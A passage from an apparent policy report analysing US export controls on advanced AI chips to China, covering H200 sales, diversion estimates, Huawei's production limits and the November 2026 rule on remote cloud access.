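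Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, supported selling American chips to China, saying that keeping them out would help Chinese competitors. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials came to a similar view. They hoped that selling the H200 while withholding newer chips would slow China's drive for independence without giving up the American lead. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said that controlled sales would strengthen the American "technology ecosystem". This is close to Clayton and colleagues' argument that a dominant supplier can keep its power longer by using it less.

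Later events do not support the argument well. The United States approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but China then restricted imports to promote its own processors, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026. Their combined peak speed is roughly that of 600,000 H100s, or about half of all the AI compute that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. Chinese companies evidently wanted the chips, since several had obtained about 10,000 each. Their government was willing to forgo them, perhaps because it doubted that the supply would last, which would have been reasonable after the reversals of 2025.

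Companies lobbied as the United States eased its rules. Huang had campaigned for months before the H200 decision, and Eastland reports that in 2025 Nvidia led a successful effort, with White House support, to remove the GAIN AI Act from the defence bill. The act would have let American customers buy AI chips before Chinese customers could. Senator Jim Banks, its sponsor, said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. This does not prove that lobbying caused either decision, since the president also wanted a trade truce and was sympathetic to exports, and might have made the same choice anyway.

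Nvidia ended its licensed H200 shipments to China in November 2026 without giving a reason. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips there in the previous quarter. By then, Congress had become more hostile to exports. Jetten attributes part of this change to unproven allegations that a contact of Huang's had worked for Chinese intelligence. Negotiators put the AI Overwatch Act into the defence bill along with the MATCH Act. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access to advanced chips, as a Commerce Department rule began to do in November.

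### Who can hold the United States to its word

The United States could make these changes without breaking an agreement because it had promised its allies nothing specific. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls recent American policy "inconsistent and mercurial" and says that the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan have to plan around it. South Korea is in the same position. In 2025 the United States withdrew the standing permission that let Samsung and SK hynix send American tools to their own factories in China, then replaced it with one-year approvals.

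Parts of US policy have stayed consistent. Neither the Biden nor the Trump administration allowed Nvidia's best chips into China, and the main restrictions on chipmaking tools have remained since 2022. The reversals concerned older processors, where the security case was weaker and people in both parties could disagree in good faith. An ally might reasonably have expected the United States to keep the core of its policy, even without a promise.

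China came closer than any other outside party to binding the United States, by obtaining exceptions to the controls. The target of a denial agreement usually has little influence over the leading supplier. But a target with a chokepoint of its own can offer the leader something valuable in return for relaxing the denial. The other members may then find that they gave up sales for an agreement whose leader has made a separate deal. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan also have chokepoints, but they depend too heavily on American protection to use them this way.

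Congress can bind a president more directly by passing a statute, which would prevent the next administration from dropping controls in exchange for magnets unless Congress agreed. But the House version of the MATCH Act expires after five years, and its obligations are owed to Congress. American officials have 60 days to restore US restrictions on an ally's machines if that ally weakens its controls, but allies get no corresponding right if the United States approves a sale that defeats the agreement's purpose.

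The drafters could have made the bargain more balanced by letting allied controls lapse, without penalty, whenever the United States relaxed its equivalent controls. The Dutch government could then have told ASML that American companies and American chips faced the same limits. The president would also have had to weigh the revenue from any chip sale to China, such as a shipment of H200s, against the return of Dutch engineers to SMIC's factories.

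## How restricted buyers still obtain chips: diversion and domestic production

Export rules can stop Nvidia from sending its best processors to China, but they constrain resellers less. Server builders such as Super Micro, Dell and Asus install the chips in machines that distributors and cloud companies buy, sometimes to resell or rent out. A supply chain that starts with one foundry therefore ends with many sellers. In August 2024 the New York Times found nearly 100 shops in China that claimed to stock restricted chips, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). If those shops were equally large, their market would have a Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, of about 0.01, compared with 0.54 for foundries. Chinese law does not forbid these shops from selling the chips, so the exporting countries have to intercept shipments before they reach China.

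China also makes its own processors. The two sources overlap, because some of Huawei's accelerators contain silicon from Taiwan and probably memory from South Korea.

### What billing records show

Sales records show who was billed, which may be a poor guide to where the chips went. In the quarter that ended in October 2024, Nvidia attributed 22% of its revenue, about $7.7 billion, to Singapore. In February 2025 a Singaporean minister told parliament that deliveries to the country accounted for only about 1% of Nvidia's revenue. Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* repeats both figures but describes the second as the share of chips used in Singapore, although it is a share of revenue. The 22% is also a quarterly figure. Singapore's share was 18% for the whole financial year to January 2025, and it returned to 22% in the quarter to July 2025.

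Most of the gap of 21 percentage points comes from large companies handling their invoices in Singapore and having the goods sent elsewhere, rather than from smuggling. Nvidia said in 2025 that customers based in the United States had placed more than 99% of the orders for data-centre processors that it billed in Singapore. That does not rule out diversion, since Super Micro, whose servers are at the centre of the largest prosecution so far, is also an American company.

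Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in November 2026 that his government knows exactly how local data centres use their chips, but that knowledge covers only the 1%. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, though it does prosecute companies that make false declarations. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million that had gone on to Malaysia. Malaysia has 117 approved data-centre projects. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that he had not yet received evidence that any tenant had re-exported chips, and that he would need to see shipping documents before he could act. Each government sees only one stage of the chips' route.

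### What prosecutors have alleged

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a senior vice president of Super Micro and two other people connected with the company. According to WTOP News' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), the indictment alleges that they got a company in Southeast Asia to order $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China. Prosecutors say the defendants used false documents and deceived auditors. Super Micro, which was not charged, said that the alleged conduct broke its rules and that it was cooperating with the government.

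Other cases have followed. *Chip-Smuggling Indictment Highlights Nvidia's Supply Chain and Export Challenges* (Hart, 2026) reports the conviction of a Super Micro contractor and a separate indictment over more than $300 million worth of servers. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts five federal prosecutions with similar features, such as legitimate-looking companies and transit through Southeast Asia. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) summarises a CBS News investigation that found some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia.

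These cases show that enforcement is slow. Epoch AI notes that the Commerce Department put a hold on shipments to the company in the Super Micro case long before the indictment made the allegations public. As in the cartel model, a slow response makes cheating more profitable. A prosecution also reveals earlier shipments but does not recover the chips.

Buyers pay up to twice the manufacturer's price for diverted chips, even though Nvidia provides no service or support for diverted systems and calls diversion "a losing proposition." The controls still raise buyers' costs, because a Chinese company that pays double gets half as many chips for its money, even if every shipment arrives.

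### Estimates of diverted chips

Prosecutors and journalists find only some of the diverted chips, so researchers have to estimate the rest.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | About 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 | Depends on sellers' own claims |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million | Projects the CNAS figure forward |
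| Epoch AI, cases and resale | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million | Unknown detection rate |
| Epoch AI, trade data | 2024–2025 | $3.2 billion gap in records | None given | Lawful trade can also leave gaps |

Later work builds on an estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington. Its model multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, while the table uses Epoch AI's more exact limits. To check the model, CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable,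 since a seller can advertise chips it does not have, and two sellers can advertise the same ones.

Epoch AI estimated the number of diverted chips in two ways. First, it added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It then adjusted this total down for false or exaggerated allegations and up for undetected cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. Second, it estimated resales in China by adapting the CNAS method, assuming between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024 and a wider range in 2025. This gave a median of about 700,000. The combined median is 660,000.

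The detection rate matters more than any other assumption. Suppose 200,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China. If authorities and journalists found 80% of all diverted chips, the total would be 250,000, but if they found 10%, it would be 2 million. Epoch AI uses a median detection rate of 25%, influenced by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, but nobody knows whether chip diversion is as easy to detect as those crimes.

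Super Micro and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, account for about 89% of the computing power in Epoch AI's table of known diversion cases. The Megaspeed figure is inferred from a gap between two counts. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 across Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Epoch AI says it is possible that none of the missing chips reached China. If diversion does depend on a few very large buyers, a handful of inspections could stop much of it. But prosecutors and reporters are most likely to find large cases, so the known cases may overstate how concentrated diversion is.

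The three estimates share much of their evidence, so their agreement confirms less than it appears to. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS result, and Epoch AI used the CNAS figures for sellers in 2024. Customs records provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the gap could have innocent causes, since customs offices may classify the same goods differently or attribute a shipment routed through a third place to different countries.

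Epoch AI estimates that diversion tripled, from a median of about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. American policy probably contributed, because stopping sales of the H20 in April 2025 reduced legal supply and made smuggling more profitable. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of restricted chips entered China in about three months. No comparable annual estimate exists yet for 2026.

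In November 2026 the United States began to require licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that buyers with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt, provided that monthly reports name the parties, the product, the quantity and the destination. The reports should help officials follow chips past the first sale. Their usefulness depends on accurate information about who owns each buyer, and the CBS investigation found problems with that information.

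### The Taiwanese silicon in Huawei's accelerators

Restricted buyers can still obtain chips made at a foundry, even though a foundry should be the easiest place to stop them because customers must hand over the full design before production begins. TSMC had not been allowed to make chips for Huawei since 2020, but in October 2024 TechInsights, which takes chips apart to study them, found TSMC silicon inside Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator. TSMC informed the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order appeared to match the part. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. The United States added Sophgo to its list of restricted companies in January 2025.

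In March 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington research institute, cited government officials who said that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies, the separate pieces of silicon cut from a wafer. Huawei's next accelerator, the 910C, uses two dies, and industry sources told the institute that about three quarters of 910Cs survived assembly. Two million dies would yield about 750,000 accelerators. If each is worth 0.8 of an H100, that comes to 600,000 H100-equivalents, so one failure at the most concentrated step may have let through nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI's median estimate for all the diverted chips.

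TSMC could tell from the design how large the die was, how many transistors it had and whether it was meant to connect to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), all of which help to identify a data-centre processor. It also knew how many wafers the customer ordered. TSMC had made Huawei's original Ascend 910 before the 2020 ban, so it had an earlier design for comparison, although public evidence does not show how closely the two designs matched. It could not tell from the design who would receive the finished chips.

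Going by the 910B's published speed, TSMC did not need to know that Huawei was involved to refuse the order, because a chip that fast required an American licence for any customer in China. But speed depends partly on how the designer runs the chip, and foundries had usually relied on designers to classify their own products. A foundry that asks too many questions may also lose an order. That risk is smaller for TSMC, given its dominance, than for a foundry with close rivals, so TSMC could have been stricter than it seems to have been.

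TSMC's dominance made the breach easier to close than diversion through many resellers, which regulators could not stop with a single instruction. In November 2024 the United States told TSMC to stop making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers, and that instruction covered most of the capacity outside China that could have filled such orders.

### New duties for foundries and packagers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reversed the burden of proof in January 2025. Foundries and packaging companies must now presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre processor unless they can show otherwise. Under the original rule, they could do so if the designer had approved or authorised status, or if a qualifying factory or packager attested that the finished chip had fewer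 than 30 billion transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, so the limit separates large AI processors from most phone chips.

Approved designers are companies that the US government has vetted by name, while authorised designers qualify mainly by where they are headquartered. The government had planned to make authorised status harder to keep after 13 April 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) postponed the change shortly before that date.

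The November 2026 rule tightened the test again. Attesting to the transistor count no longer helps if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, another country on certain American control lists, or one of the five countries that now need licences. The designer generally has to be approved or authorised; otherwise, a foundry needs a licence for the most capable chips, whatever the destination. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes the production of Chinese-designed chips at foreign foundries as one of three routes the rule was meant to close, along with diversion and rented computing.

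Under these terms, a Chinese designer like Sophgo would have needed American approval to place its order. The rule would do less against a company with a respectable headquarters elsewhere that concealed its real customer. It also affects designers unconnected to China. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), Israel is outside the group of countries whose companies can be authorised, so Israeli designers of advanced chips need approval by name and face immediate disruption without it.

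### Chinese processors and their output

Huawei expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Nvidia's data-centre business took in more than $190 billion in the year to January 2026, so Huawei's AI processor revenue for 2025 was about 4% of that.

A comparison by computing speed gives a similar result. Huawei aimed to make roughly 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR accelerators in 2026. It says each performs a thousand trillion 8-bit operations a second, about half the speed of an H100, so the target equals about 380,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than the 600,000 H200s that were waiting in Hong Kong in November. It also equals about 170,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 processors. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia had shipped six million Blackwell units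 in four quarters, which is three million processors because he counted the two dies in each one separately. Huawei's target for 2026 is therefore about 6% of what Nvidia shipped in those four quarters. The gap is growing in absolute terms, since Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which helps Google produce its own processors, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

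SMIC makes the 950PR without EUV machines, so it has to expose the wafer several times to draw the finest patterns, which adds cost and chances for error. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC gets substantially fewer working dies from each wafer than TSMC does, but gives no percentage. The last widely reported figure is from February 2025, when the Financial Times put the yield of Huawei's newest AI processors at close to 40%, twice the level of a year earlier.

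Even a poor yield may not be the main limit on Huawei's output. If a wafer has room for 60 large dies and 40% of them work, each wafer produces 24 working dies. Making 750,000 single-die processors a year would then take about 31,000 wafers, or 2,600 a month. SMIC reportedly plans to increase its 7- and 5-nanometre capacity fivefold, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies that it started with about 20,000. Phone chips and other products use much of that capacity, and a processor with two large dies would need twice as many wafers, but the figures still suggest that something other than wafers is also limiting Huawei.

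### Memory as the scarcer part

Memory is the likeliest bottleneck in China's domestic production of advanced chips. In December 2024 the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that nearly two years later no Chinese company could produce it in volume. CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary DRAM, has reportedly begun trial production of a recent type of HBM. Huawei designs its own HBM but does not say who makes it.

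Chinese prices for AI chips reflect the shortage. According to CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, Chinese makers of AI chips raised their prices by 20% to 50% within two months in the summer of 2026. The price of the 950PR rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000. A source told Reuters that Chinese companies had been getting foreign HBM through the grey market, at extra cost. Diversion therefore supplies some of the parts for domestic production as well as finished chips, so closing the grey market would reduce the supply of both diverted and domestically made chips.

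CXMT may eventually solve the HBM problem. It runs three DRAM factories, each able to process about 100,000 wafers a month, and its planned expansion could bring the total to more than 600,000. But HBM requires stacking and connecting several memory chips reliably, so a company that makes ordinary DRAM very well can still fail to make HBM.

### Lithography and a disputed report

China has no known factory that uses EUV machines. In June 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML that the US government believed an EUV machine might be operating in China, according to *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026). American officials said they had information about exports of related equipment but declined to publish it. ASML denied the accusation, saying it had never sent China an EUV machine or any part specially designed for one.

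An ASML presentation counted 314 EUV machines in operation worldwide and 26 retired ones, none of them in China. Shilov (2026), in *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*, adds that each machine weighs 180 tonnes and that customers cannot move one without ASML's help. The machines also send data to the company continuously, so it would notice if one stopped transmitting. These claims come from the accused company, but outsiders could check them far more easily than any count of chips. There are only 340 machines to inspect, while there are millions of AI chips, and one person can carry several. Without published evidence for the US government's claim that a machine was shipped, ASML's account is more convincing.

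China is also trying to build its own EUV machine. According to Verdict's *ASML asserts compliance with China export controls on EUV machines* (2026), Reuters reported in December 2025 that researchers led by former ASML engineers had developed a prototype. It could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. Some people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for doing so.

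### Whether controls speed up substitution

Critics of the controls point to how quickly Nvidia lost the Chinese market. Late in 2024 it still supplied the vast majority of the AI chips that Chinese cloud companies used, but by May 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, put its share at zero. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) describes the two companies as set to dominate, and analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect local products to take nearly all of the market.

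Chinese AI developers are adapting their software to domestic chips. DeepSeek, a leading developer, adapted its V4 model to Huawei's processors and gave Huawei early access that it did not offer Nvidia or AMD. This shift could outlast the export controls, because engineers who have rewritten their programs for Huawei's chips will have less reason to return to Nvidia.

Market share is a poor measure of the American controls' effect because the Chinese government itself turned away many H20s and H200s. It had also been supporting a domestic chip industry for years before the broad American controls began in 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and Huawei announced the first Ascend processors in 2018.

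CXMT is the best evidence that rivals would have appeared even without export controls. The United States never banned sales of ordinary DRAM to China, so CXMT had no protected market at home, yet it took 9.5% of world DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026. High memory prices turned its loss into a profit of ¥132 billion ($19.6 billion) in the first nine months of the year, much as they helped South Korean producers in the late 1980s. This time prices rose because of a worldwide shortage, caused largely by demand for AI hardware.

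Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* argues that Chinese chipmakers will stay constrained, because controls on chipmaking tools raise the cost of large-scale production and weak software makes Chinese chips harder to use. It predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years. DeepSeek's work with Huawei weakens the argument about software. The price rises of 2026 support the argument about production, because Huawei and Cambricon would have less scope to raise prices if they could easily make more chips.

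Much of the disagreement comes from treating all the controls as one policy. Banning processor sales to China gives Chinese chipmakers customers, while banning sales of memory or lithography machines makes it harder for those chipmakers to supply them. A government that mainly wanted to slow China's chip industry would therefore restrict tools and memory more tightly than finished chips, which is roughly the case American officials made for selling the H200. But finished chips immediately add to the buyer's computing power. Which policy is better depends on whether a government worries more about China's computing power next year or its manufacturing capacity in ten years.

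### How much each route may supply

According to Epoch AI's figures, at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned about 1.16 million H100-equivalents that they had imported legally or bought from Huawei, not counting diverted chips. Epoch AI puts legal imports of the H20 at about 220,000 H100-equivalents, and the Huawei chips with TSMC dies may account for up to 600,000. The rest, at least roughly 340,000, would be older legal imports and Huawei chips with dies made in China.

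| Route | H100-equivalents | Share if 290,000 were diverted | Share if 660,000 were diverted | Share if 1.6 million were diverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverted Nvidia chips | 290,000–1.6 million | 20% | 36% | 58% |
| Legal H20 imports | About 220,000 | 15% | 12% | 8% |
| Huawei chips with TSMC dies | Up to 600,000 | 41% | 33% | 22% |
| Other legal imports and Chinese-made dies | At least 340,000 | 23% | 19% | 12% |

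The third row is the second least certain, after the first. It assumes that Huawei had used all two million dies by the end of 2025. Any dies still in storage would move computing power from the third row to the fourth. The table also leaves out Cambricon and other smaller Chinese makers, and all the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Even so, most of China's computing power at that time probably came from chips made by foreign foundries and obtained through legal sales, diversion or the TSMC breach. The foreign share should fall as Huawei's output grows and its stock of Taiwanese dies runs out, so foreign suppliers' leverage over China is likely to weaken even if they stop every diverted shipment.

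The range in the first row would also complicate an agreement on use. China had between 1.45 million and 2.76 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to these figures. If governments had agreed to cap its stock at 2 million, they could not have told whether it was already over the limit.

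## Whether rented cloud compute can be brought under an agreement

A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's best processors may still be able to rent them in a Malaysian data centre, send its data over the internet and download the finished AI model. The chips never enter China, so there is no shipment to China for customs officers to stop.

A cloud provider keeps the hardware and can end a customer's access within minutes. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored them within days, after Nayara went to court. A company that owns its chips could keep running them for years after a supplier cut it off. Renting therefore makes it easier for suppliers to deny compute after a breach, but it also makes assured access more fragile, because a renter has no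 stock of chips to fall back on.

Cutting off a customer does not undo what it has already computed. If the provider discovers a forbidden three-month training run in the fourth month, the customer already has its model. The customer can also open an account elsewhere, or spread its work over several providers so that none of them sees the total. Running a model to answer users' questions is easy to divide this way, but a single large training run is harder because the chips have to exchange results constantly over fast connections.

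### Why export rules left renting alone

American export law regulates the transfer of goods, software and technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to advise that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider transfers none of these to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

In October 2023 BIS began to require licences for advanced chips going to almost any country if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. That stopped Chinese companies from buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. BIS confirmed this in May 2026 in guidance described in Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But BIS did not say whether a chip in someone else's data centre was "for" the Chinese company that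 rented it. According to National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, partly because companies there built data centres to serve Chinese customers.

In May 2025, BIS partly addressed renting by telling chip sellers to treat a cloud company that trained models for Chinese customers as a warning sign of possible military-intelligence or weapons uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Lawyers generally took this to mean that ordinary commercial renting was still allowed.

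### What Chinese companies have rented

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is the best-known example. In January 2025 the chip analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that the company was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud providers. He also said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. His figure probably includes planned sites, because three gigawatts would power around two million H100s at about 1.4 kilowatts each, including servers and cooling.

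The Wall Street Journal reported two smaller cases in 2025. In one, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding training data, because sending it over the internet would have taken months. They used about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips and took the results home. In the other, an Indonesian telecoms company bought 32 racks of Nvidia's Blackwell processors, about 2,300 chips, for INF Tech, a Shanghai AI company, to use. The deal appeared to be legal at the time, and INF Tech said it did no military research.

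These cases do not provide a total for rented computing power, and it is unclear how much should be added to the estimates of what Chinese companies own.

### What a cloud provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gave the fullest early account of how cloud companies could help enforce AI rules. It compares these companies to banks, which must check customers' identities and watch for illicit money, and to airlines, which keep passenger records and can refuse boarding. A compute provider could similarly protect AI systems from theft, keep records of large customers, verify what those customers report and cut off any that break the rules.

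Providers already collect much of the necessary information in order to send bills and manage their machines.

| What a regulator might ask | What the provider has | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | Contract, payment details, identity documents | A front company can sign for the real user |
| How much compute did it use? | Number and type of chips, hours rented | No view of what it rents elsewhere |
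| Was it training a model or running one? | Power use, network traffic and other technical data | A customer could disguise the pattern |
| What data did it train on? Did it run a safety test? | Nothing conclusive without the customer's code and data | Inspection would expose trade secrets |

Heim and colleagues think providers could probably answer the first three questions with existing techniques, but that the last would need new methods for proving facts about a computation without revealing its contents. They also acknowledge that workload classification has to become harder to evade. A customer could try to hide a training run by pausing it at intervals or mixing it with other work, though this would slow the run.

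The scheme works less well when the provider and the AI developer are the same company. Google, for example, trains its own models in its own data centres and would be reporting on itself. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to internal use, but the regulator would still lack the main advantage of an intermediary, which is a second company with its own records and less reason to lie.

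### American attempts before the 2026 rule

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and to report those that trained large AI models capable of aiding cyberattacks. The identity checks were based on a January 2021 executive order on foreign hackers who rented American servers. The reporting requirement was based on Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The department does not appear to have issued a final rule under either order.

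The AI Diffusion Rule, published by the Biden administration in January 2025, would have controlled where cloud companies put their chips. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that an approved American or allied company could have built data centres in most of the world without further licences if it kept at least 75% of its advanced chips in the United States and certain partner countries. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after what Morrison Foerster describe as protests from industry and American partners and allies.

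The Remote Access Security Act would settle the legal question by giving BIS explicit power over access through the cloud. The House of Representatives passed versions in September 2024 and January 2026, but the bill has not become law and will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. BIS had supported the bill, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that BIS thought it needed the new power. BIS then issued a rule on remote access even though the bill had not become law.

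BIS regulated renting in one narrow setting before November. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule under which it reviews H200 sales to China, requires buyers there to check their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the seller knows that the centre provides, or will provide, a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered in Macau or one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS decides applications case by case.

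BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is

1,979 × 8 = 15,832,

and the threshold in H100s is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96.

A data centre can therefore provide up to 757 H100s without a licence. The limit is lower for newer chips. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200s, or five racks of 72, would exceed it. INF Tech's 32 racks would have been almost seven times the limit.

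The American threshold limits computing speed but not total computation. A customer that ran 757 H100s for a year at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would complete about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the 10²⁵ at which the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A customer willing to wait could train a fairly large model while staying below the threshold, though leading developers now use over a thousand times as many chips.

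A provider cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work among its own buildings, because BIS adds up the compute in "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads as one system, even if the links are only digital. The rule also covers indirect access. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), the compute counts if a customer from another country uses it to train models for a Chinese company, or supplies models to one. The compute used by a Singaporean developer might therefore count if the developer sold its chatbot to a Chinese bank.

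Chip sellers must obtain a data centre's identity checks on its customers, including whether anyone in the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. This resembles a treaty that counts a refused inspection as a breach.

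If a data centre starts to provide Chinese customers with more compute than the threshold after the chips are sold, BIS treats the change as a new transfer of the chips, and the operator needs a licence even if it did not import them. Operators that were already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that BIS has not identified which existing prohibition such a licence would lift.

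Data centres may exceed the threshold without a licence if they report the arrangement to BIS and provide the compute only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content. BIS reasons that online shops and social media companies do not pose the same security threat. The exemption could be valuable to ByteDance, whose main products depend on such systems. It excludes any system that generates text, images or software, but the same chips can train a language model. To know which kind of system a customer is running, a provider would need to understand the customer's software or take the customer's word for it. The exemption therefore makes a rule about who the customer is depend on the kind of verification that Heim and colleagues found hardest.

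The rule also created the licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Legal 500 write that BIS will consider how well each country enforces export controls and cooperates with American officials. BIS threatens governments that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower standing in the American control system. It could also put companies on its Entity List, which would stop them from buying many American goods without a licence, or temporarily ban exports to them.

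A large gap remains for Chinese companies that rent from data centres inside the United States. The National Law Review concludes that the rule does not cover them, because BIS regulates exports and the chips they use have not left the country. The 2024 proposal would at least have required providers in the United States to identify these customers. American companies must, however, observe the threshold at their data centres abroad.

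### Responses from governments and companies

Host governments have been more willing to offer information than to enforce controls. Singapore's government claims to know how local data centres use their chips but leaves enforcing American controls to the United States. Shortly before BIS issued the rule, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

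Electricity records would help reveal undeclared data centres, but not small rentals inside declared ones. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 758 H100s use only about one megawatt. In its 2025 guidance, BIS told exporters to look closely at sites above ten megawatts. Power use also does not indicate the customer's nationality.

China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures. The Chinese regulations that could penalise ASML for obeying American law might also apply to cloud companies. A Singaporean cloud company with business in China might then face American penalties for keeping its Chinese customers or Chinese penalties for dropping them.

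The rule is already in force, but companies can comment on it until 19 January 2027. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns in *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) that existing contracts may not entitle providers to information about their customers' customers. Morrison Foerster, another law firm, suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest. It also lists the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as topics for comment.

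The sharpest dispute is over whether BIS's 2023 rule covered past rentals. BIS now maintains that the rule always applied if a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than half of a data centre's computing capacity, and it invites companies in breach to report themselves. On that reading, the sale of racks for INF Tech may have needed a licence after all, depending on how much of the data centre's capacity INF Tech used. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable", and they are hard to reconcile with the agency's older advice. BIS can reply that chips bought to serve one Chinese customer are "for" that customer in any ordinary sense. Whichever view is right, foreign companies have learned that the US may later treat an activity they thought lawful as a violation, which weakens any American promise of stable terms.

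### Whether having a few large providers helps

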